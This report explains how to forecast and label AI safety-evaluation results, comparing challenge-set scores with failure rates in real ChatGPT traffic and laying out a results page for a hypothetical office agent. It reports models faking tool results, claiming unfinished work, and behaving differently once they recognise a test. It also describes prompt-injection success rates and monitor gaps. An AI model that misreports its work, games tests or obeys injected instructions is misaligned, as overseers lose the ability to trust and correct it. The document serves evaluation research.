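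Grading errors can widen the gap between challenge-set results and failure rates in use. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hate on the challenging prompts to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. The estimate for ordinary use also has known biases and leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the real failure rate to be lower.

The gap between the failure rate on challenging prompts and the rate in real traffic varies by category. Williams and colleagues published both rates for the earlier model GPT-5.4, with the real-traffic rate measured after release.

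| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content in the challenge set, but only an eighth as often in use. It had no failures on non-violent wrongdoing (helping with illegal acts that involve no violence) in the challenge set, but failed about 11 times in every 100,000 turns in use. A developer therefore can't divide every challenge-set failure rate by 300 to get a rate in use. A challenge set could still help forecast failures if its failure rate rose and fell with the rate in use.

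### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in a June 2026 study of simulated deployment. As OpenAI later did with Astra, they had a newer model write the next response in past conversations, which they drew at random from ChatGPT traffic. An automated audit searched the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded each response for 20 known kinds, and the researchers used the share it flagged as their forecast. After release, the same grader examined the new model's real traffic.

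Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly misleading conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out Enterprise accounts, software that calls the models directly, Codex, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improvement. Its failure rates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

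The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most credible. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. For the older models, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumed that each failure rate would stay the same as in the previous model's deployment. The other converted challenge-set results into rates with a formula fitted separately to each category:

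log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

The fit used three models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which is very few for estimating two numbers. Only someone who has the real rates for earlier models can make the conversion.

### Predicting the direction of change

For nine content categories and three model changes, the researchers checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

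| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The study's main result is that, for large changes, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the challenge set in 54%. This makes the challenge set look a little worse than it was, because three of its six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the set could not predict any change. Missing those changes is a real weakness, since the rate of extremist content in use rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but it is different from predicting a change in the wrong direction. In the ten other cases, the challenge set was right seven times and the simulation nine times.

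The simulation was right in five large-change cases that the challenge set missed, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same categories recur across models.

For smaller changes, neither method did much better than a coin toss. Small changes matter less, but a developer learns only after release which categories have changed a lot, so it cannot know in advance whether the 92% record applies to a particular forecast.

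A new version of the office agent can do better on a challenge set and still fail more often in use. Suppose each version always gets the same result on the same task, and the company keeps all 3,900 of last month's failures as a test. A new version completes 2,000 of them but fails 2,500 tasks that the old version completed. The failure rate on the test falls from 100% to 49%, while the failure rate in use rises from 3.9% to 4.4%. The test contains only tasks that the old version failed, so it includes none of the 2,500 new failures. Replaying the whole month's tasks would reveal them.

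### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the simulation's forecasts. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and last period's rates would probably correlate strongly too.

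The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 turns. The challenge set had no forecasts for misleading conduct.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | From challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
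| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The simulation plausibly predicts failure rates better than the challenge set, but the evidence is not secure. Its forecasts were more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the challenge-set forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation was more accurate in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The forecasts registered before release were more accurate in seven of nine, but with a p-value of 0.13.

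When challenge-set results were converted into forecasts using past data, seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about two of the actual failure rate in use. The other two were too low, by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts in either category, which gave the formula very little information for estimating a rate.

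The simulation did not outperform the assumption that the failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. In the nine content categories, the median error works out at about 1.4-fold for the previous model's rate, 1.5-fold for the simulation and 1.9-fold for the challenge set.

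This doesn't show that the simulation and last period's rate are equally good. The test gives most weight to common behaviours, and the results for two of them nearly cancelled out. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it badly underestimated fabricated facts. Last period's rate also can't predict a change, and predicting changes is the main reason to forecast before a release.

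### Where the errors came from

The 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier was the worst miss. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a sharp fall from the previous model's rate, but the real rate more than tripled. The audit would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, before release, when the behaviour was new. However, one success with a fairly common fault is weak evidence of how many others the audit would find.

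To find the sources of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared its replayed behaviour with its real behaviour in them, so any difference had to come from the replay itself. They also compared its replays on old and new conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. Imperfect replay caused the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

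Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this. Tool use is harder to replay, because a web search or a file may return something different a month later.

Changes in use could also matter more for other products. In the earlier example, where administrators began to use the office agent more, replaying the old month's tasks with the new version would forecast a failure rate of 2.9% even if every replay were perfect, while the real rate would be 8.1%.

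A failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused the variation. The researchers think drawing only on the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

### Models that recognise a test

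A model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 carry out tasks and then asked separate copies of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Their reasoning mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

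A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs on tests of scheming (covertly working against the people in charge) and in 1.2% of runs on tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. One possible reason for the lower rate in replays, given in a reply in the discussion of Williams and colleagues' forum post, is that tool errors and other surprises tend to prompt such thoughts, and the chat replays did not fully reproduce them.

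Selecting hard cases usually makes a measured failure rate higher than in ordinary use, while evaluation awareness usually makes it lower, because a model can behave better when it recognises a test. Awareness therefore probably explains little of the harassment gap, especially since OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations. It matters more for artificial tests of agents. If an agent can recognise a difficult test, the company can't treat a low failure rate on it as an upper limit for real use.

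### Agents with simulated tools

The forecasts described so far are for chat. Agent tasks are much harder to replay faithfully because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, as OpenAI later did for Astra. Their simulation covered about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could see the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

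That result may make the simulator look better than it is. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, where its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

Accurately replaying an old model's behaviour doesn't prove that forecasts for a new model are right. The study forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour in coding but did not compare the forecast with later use. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the replay pointed to slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it mild. Such a forecast also leaves out whatever the monitor misses. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still detected most severe cases in that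 category but rated fewer than half of them as severe.

The office agent's owner could replay a refund request against a copy of the customer's account from the day of the request. But if the new version asked the customer a question the old one had not, the log would contain no answer. The owner would then have to stop the replay or simulate the customer, which brings back the problems of simulated users.

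### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate, they were right 63.9% of the time.

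*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not for plans that depend on the exact rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two messages from the user. To evaluate agents, an auditor needs a newer collection that includes tool use.

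When the grader could not see the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor would also lack, the average error for misleading conduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Estimates of concealed uncertainty worsened much more, presumably because a grader can rarely tell from the answer alone that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also found the best evidence in favour of adversarial tests. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). An adversarial test may therefore put models in the right order even if its failure rates mean little in themselves.

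However, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may reflect general quality, such as fewer invented facts, rather than serious misconduct. They also had to infer some models' names from release dates on a chart. The models spanned several developers and generations, and models that differ greatly are easier to rank than a developer's successive versions, which differ less.

### Later forecasts and outside reactions

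OpenAI never checked the 0.056% estimate for GPT-5.5 against real use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. The revised method forecasts 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the earlier estimate of 56 for GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the revised method, so most of the drop must come from the method rather than the model. If GPT-5.5's rate was also around 9 per 100,000, its failure rate on challenging prompts was about 2,000 times its rate in use, not 300 times.

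OpenAI now compares simulations of the old and new models with each other, so that faults common to both partly cancel out. When OpenAI used the revised method to replay GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold. The next step should be to test whether forecasts for a new model have improved as much.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the main result by early October 2026, and doing so would require another company's private logs. There has been little public discussion. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% but not the failure to beat last period's rate. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the greater attention to real traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful remarks, as long as they are rare in practice. That is a reasonable view of hate speech, but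 it would be a poor policy for payroll theft, where a single success may cause serious harm.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: the test needs enough data, its inputs must represent real use, and good results must carry over to inputs outside the test. Kaur does not test OpenAI's method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise argues that attack success rates must validly measure a population quantity before anyone uses them to compare systems. Replayed traffic represents real use much better than a challenge set does, but it provides too little data when failures are rare. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

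Challenge sets need far fewer runs. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform on the test, and hard inputs can make that difference much larger. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate of harassment. If the old rate is 56 per 100,000 turns, the developer needs to replay about 84,000 turns for each model. If the failure rate on challenging prompts also halves, from 17.8% to 8.9%, about 225 prompts for each model are enough. The smaller sample is useful only if the two rates change together, and OpenAI's results show that they sometimes do not.

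Williams and colleagues want to keep challenge sets for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures. They also note that old conversations may not reveal faults in a model's new abilities. If the office agent gained the power to change salaries, earlier logs would contain no requests to do so, and the company would have to write its own tests before switching the feature on.

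## How to label and lay out the results

Each number needs a label that makes clear what it measures. Version D of the office agent completes 96.1% of ordinary tasks and resists 98% of single attacks in a test. Attackers who could make 15 attempts at each of 100 goals would achieve about 26 of them, but a reader who sees the two percentages side by side without labels might conclude that the agent handles attackers slightly better than office work.

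### What a label contains

The table gives a full label for the attack test and a mistake that each entry prevents.

| Item | Entry for the attack test | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often can an outsider make the agent do something harmful? | "The agent fails at 26% of its work" |
| Source of the inputs | Emails by hired testers, none used in training | "Customers sent these emails" |
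| Selection rule | Every attack counts, including those that failed | "The testers kept only attacks that worked" |
| Models used for selection | None | "The set consists of this agent's own past failures" |
| Unit | Attack goals | "26% of malicious emails succeed" |
| Weights | Every goal counts equally | "Common attacks count for more" |
| Attempts | 15 per goal | "An attacker with one try has a 26% chance" |
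| Safeguards | Mail filter off | "Attacks succeed this often with the filter on" |
| Date and version | Version D, September 2026 | "This applies to the version released last week" |
| 95% interval | 17% to 35%, for similar goals | "A rival at 30% is clearly worse" |

For the 96.1%, the source would be logged tasks, the weights would be each segment's share of use, and the agent would get one attempt at each task.

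The unit of measurement can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, a difference that a user who wants an error-free answer would barely notice. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

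A figure can also lose its meaning if someone copies it without its unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the users, not how often the model made mistakes.

Readers need to know which models' failures shaped a test before they compare scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test for gender stereotypes with over 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers these prompts ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10 before publishing it. One divisor is unlikely to suit every model. In the disallowed-content categories where GPT-5.4 failed both on the challenge set and in use, its failure rate on the challenge set was 60 to 1,230 times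 its rate in use. A label for a converted score should include the raw score and the evidence for the conversion.

In the same card, OpenAI warned that its two prompt-injection tests came from its training data, so they don't show how the model handles new attacks. Any overlap with the training data therefore belongs in the entry for the source of the inputs.

The safeguards active during testing can differ between tables in the same document. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, but tested its behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The two sets of scores therefore cover different systems as well as different users.

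An interval needs a note on which kind of variation it covers. OpenAI calculated intervals for some capability tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems, and acknowledged that this can understate the uncertainty. A model that passed every attempt at ten problems would get an interval from 100% to 100%, even though it might fail an eleventh.

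The date matters because developers revise both their tests and their results. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test. It also warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since policies, graders and datasets change.

### How the label on the Production Benchmarks changed

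OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks on July 17, 2025, in the system card for ChatGPT agent. It described the conversations as "representative of production data", but also said it had designed the set to be harder than its standard test and expected lower scores. These descriptions conflict unless "representative" referred to the form of the conversations, such as their languages and length, rather than their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the description on August 7.

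A reader of either card could easily misjudge how the models behave in use. ChatGPT agent scored 0.803 for threatening harassment, which means 19.7% of its responses broke the policy. If the test conversations were representative, about one in five real conversations of that kind would go wrong. The agent also had a perfect score for hate on the standard test but only 0.926 for non-violent hate on the new one, because OpenAI had made the new test harder. Someone who took the tests' names literally might instead conclude that the agent behaved worse with real users than in the laboratory.

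By October 27, OpenAI had added a clear warning to its results. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. On a new mental-health test in the addendum, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273. Without the warning, a reader could conclude that ChatGPT had mishandled nearly three-quarters of its conversations with people who showed signs of delusions or mania.

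OpenAI had changed the description by November 12. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) called the conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". OpenAI also explained that its offline tests typically use very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad responses from past models. Few readers would have guessed this from the word "production". Willison still found the card frustrating because it gave almost no detail about the tests beyond the category names.

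The March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 put results for challenging prompts and replayed ordinary traffic under separate headings, but both headings included "Production Benchmarks", and higher scores were better in both. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy in ordinary use, while the model scored 0.790 on challenging prompts. The two figures appear to be on the same scale, so the difference looks like an inconsistency.

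The April card for GPT-5.5 was clearer because OpenAI used the name only for the challenging set and gave the estimate for ordinary use as a violation rate, the 0.056% discussed earlier. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, correctly described the challenging set as deliberately built around the hardest cases, so at least one outside reader understood the label. OpenAI kept both the November description and the warning in its September card for Astra.

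### Reports that contain both kinds of result

The sycophancy table in the GPT-5 card puts two kinds of result in one column. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The column first lists scores on a fixed set of messages (0.145 for GPT-4o, and 0.052 and 0.040 for two versions of GPT-5), then changes in sycophancy in real traffic (−0.69 for free users and −0.75 for paying users). Its heading notes that lower is better, so a reader who overlooks the separate column for type of test could mistake −0.75 for a very good score.

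The two types of evidence agreed fairly well for GPT-5's main model, since its score on the fixed messages fell by 64%, but less well after the October update for sensitive conversations. The table compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version, using the percentages in OpenAI's post.

| Area | Poor responses to challenging conversations | Fall on challenging conversations | Fall in production traffic |
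|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

On mental health and emotional reliance, the improvement looks larger in the challenging conversations than in production traffic. If OpenAI chose many of those conversations because the August version had handled them badly, that choice explains part of the difference. OpenAI mentions only "existing models", so nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. The self-harm figure for production traffic also reflects additional safeguards, so it is a poor measure of the change in the model alone.

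A model can do worse on a challenge set while doing better in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on challenging conversations about emotional reliance, but better in early tests with real users, with high statistical confidence. Both results could be right if the model had improved on common cases and got worse on extreme ones. Averaging the two would have made it look as if little had changed.

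Good practices are scattered across developers' reports. A company that reports on its own agent can give a separate prompt-injection rate for each setting, as Anthropic does, and put the number of severe actions beside the number of tasks, as OpenAI does in the Astra card.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. No final version appears to have come out by early October.

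According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims. In the draft, NIST treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments.

In the comment, the group behind the twelve reliability measures asks NIST to go further. The group wants evaluators to report the worst outcomes, how severe the failures were, and how much each task's results varied between runs. It also wants a warning that a single run doesn't establish reliable performance. All of these would help the office agent's owner, but none separates a challenge-set score from a rate in ordinary use.

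The most recent official document is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the test leaves out, and consider whether the test is meant to predict a real-world outcome. This information would fill in the "question" entry on a label and much of the entry for the source of the inputs. The network also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and the result of that check would be useful on any label.

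But the network's guidance excludes attack testing, agents and the interpretation of results. A developer that follows it will describe a benchmark score well, but will find no advice on how to present that score beside an attack success rate. For agents, the network refers readers to other work, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

NIST is also drafting a standard for AI documentation. Its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to claim conformity, so a buyer who wants a complete label will usually have to ask for one in the contract.

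### A one-page report for the office agent

The company can fit the main results for version D on one page. The page begins by recommending that the company use the agent for calendar, email and drafting tasks, have staff check its refunds, and leave account and permission changes to staff. The figures for ordinary use in September 2026 follow.

| Ordinary use | Result | 95% interval | Evidence |
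|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, weighted by share of use | 96.1% success | 95.1% to 97.1% | 2,000 checked tasks |
| Calendar and email (70% of tasks) | 98% success | 96.8% to 99.2% | 500 checked tasks |
| Drafting (20%) | 95% success | 93.1% to 96.9% | 500 checked tasks |
| Refunds (9%) | 90% success | 87.4% to 92.6% | 500 checked tasks |
| Account and permission changes (1%) | 40% success | 35.7% to 44.3% | 500 checked tasks |
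| Slowest 5% of tasks | Over 60 seconds; average 90 seconds | Not needed | Logs of all 100,000 tasks |
| Lasting harm to a person or the company | None found | At most 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks drawn at random |

The attack test has its own heading and table.

| Deliberate attacks, mail filter off | Result | 95% interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved within 15 attempts | 26 of 100 | 17% to 35% | 100 goals |
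| Single attempts that succeeded | 30 of 1,500 | 1.3% to 2.7% | 15 attempts at every goal |

A note below the tables should complete the label by listing who graded the tasks, which safeguards were on during ordinary use, and which traffic was missing from the logs. It should also state that nobody knows how often real attackers target the agent, so readers can't use the second table to estimate the number of breaches a month.

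The check for lasting harm needs its own random sample because account changes make up a quarter of the 2,000 tasks in the segment sample but only 1% of real use. "None found" should always appear with its upper bound, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow 100 such failures a month. If customers have reported any such failures, the company should add them to the same row, because a known leak matters more than a sample with no leaks.

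The logs cover every September task, so the time measure needs no interval unless it is used to forecast October. A company that wants the agent to work unattended should add a row for pass^5 on its recurring tasks.

### Why the attack result stays out of the average

Averaging the agent's success rate in ordinary use with its resistance to attack gives a single score that depends on how many attempts the testers allowed.

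| Attempts at each goal | Goals resisted | Mean with the 96.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 15 | 74% | 85% |
| 100 | 13% | 55% |

The agent is the same in every row, so the company could raise its score by 42 points just by shortening the test.

The combined score can also rise after a bad change. Suppose a new version cuts the success rate of a single attack attempt from 2% to 0.2% but completes only 80% of ordinary tasks. It resists 97% of attack goals at 15 attempts each, and its combined score rises from 85% to 88.5%, but the manager would face 20,000 failures a month instead of 3,900.

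Weighting results by share of use can hide the security result. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack and 2% of those attacks succeed, attacks lower the overall success rate by only 0.0002 percentage points, even though one successful attack could cost more than all the month's ordinary failures. Equal weights count the attack test as half of the agent's work. If the results have to be combined, it is better to use expected costs, with a stated range for the number of attacks.

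### More figures, more to choose from

A company that publishes many figures gives its marketing department more to choose from. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the agent disregarded irrelevant or malicious instructions in 99.5% of synthetic text-based examples. In the visual browser, it succeeded against 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data and send it out. Both figures are correct, but an advertisement would probably feature the 99.5%.

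Someone citing the October update's mental health results could similarly choose between the 89% fall on challenging conversations and the 65% fall in production traffic. They could also cite the 39% fall that clinicians found on challenging conversations, though the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5.

A company can guard against selective reporting by fixing the segments, row order and headline figure before the test and keeping them the same across releases. Publishing a single figure doesn't prevent selective reporting, because the company still chooses which one to publish and readers can't see the alternatives. The company can add a row when a new kind of work appears, but it should explain any removal and show the removed row's last result. It can also include the worst segment in the headline, as in "96.1% overall, 40% on account and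 permission changes".

These rules work only if somebody enforces them. A buyer can require the table in the contract, but the public has to rely on the company's usual practice or on an outside evaluator.

### When a buyer needs one figure

A buyer comparing 20 products can't study 20 pages of results, so a single figure is a reasonable way to make a shortlist. The population-weighted average is adequate for this if its label gives the weights and the buyer's mix of work is similar to the mix those weights reflect.

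The final choice depends on the buyer's circumstances. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. Princeton University researchers note that 90% accuracy may be adequate for an agent that works alongside a person but not for one that works alone.

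With the segment rates, buyers can put in their own costs and calculate an expected cost per task.

The bound on severe harm should stay out of such a figure, for much the same reason that Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score. A buyer can treat the bound as a minimum standard and rule out any agent without enough evidence that it meets that standard, whatever its average.

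### When people repeat a score without its label

People may drop even a good label when they quote a result, as the miscited scores from adversarial language tests showed. Developers can also lose part of a label in their own summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which shortens the opening of the Astra card, mentions "challenging requests drawn from production" but omits the warning about average traffic. The omission does little harm because the overview gives no error rate for those requests.

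A more important omission concerns the finding that Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. In the card, OpenAI follows this result with a reference to the limits of the evidence, including the model's awareness of being tested. The overview reports the result without that reference, so a journalist who reads only the overview would have no reason to look for those limits.

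The company can make people less likely to drop the most important parts of the label by including them in the result's name. "Attackers achieved 26 of 100 goals with 15 attempts at each" is harder to misuse than "74% robust" because it is hard to repeat without the number of attempts. Using counts for attacks and percentages for ordinary use also makes it less likely that somebody will average the two together by accident. The name should also include the date, since an old score may remain in presentations for years after it is corrected.

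These steps make honest mistakes less likely and let anyone who sees a claim check it against the original page. They won't stop someone who misquotes the results on purpose.

### Attackers and private information

Detailed results can help attackers. OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's success rates against several kinds of prompt injection but withheld the specific attacks to avoid giving others a guide. This is a sensible compromise. If attacks on version E of the office agent always achieve two of 100 goals, the company can publish "2 of 100" immediately and name the two goals once it has fixed them.

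If the company keeps the challenge set secret, outsiders can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong agent or weak testers. The company could let an independent evaluator see the full set under a confidentiality agreement and publish the evaluator's opinion of it. Buyers with a lot at stake could ask for the same access.

Small segments can expose individual users. Suppose the company breaks down failed account changes by office, and one of its 20 administrators works alone in a branch. The branch's row would reveal how many changes that administrator requested and how many failed. Leaving the row blank wouldn't hide the failures if the page shows 600 in total and 570 in the other offices, because anyone can subtract to get the missing 30.

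Merging the branch with another office solves this if the combined group is too large for anyone in it to work out a colleague's figures. But merging may also hide a real problem in the branch, so the company should keep the detailed table for the few employees who need it to fix the agent, and publish the merged table with a note that it combines small groups.
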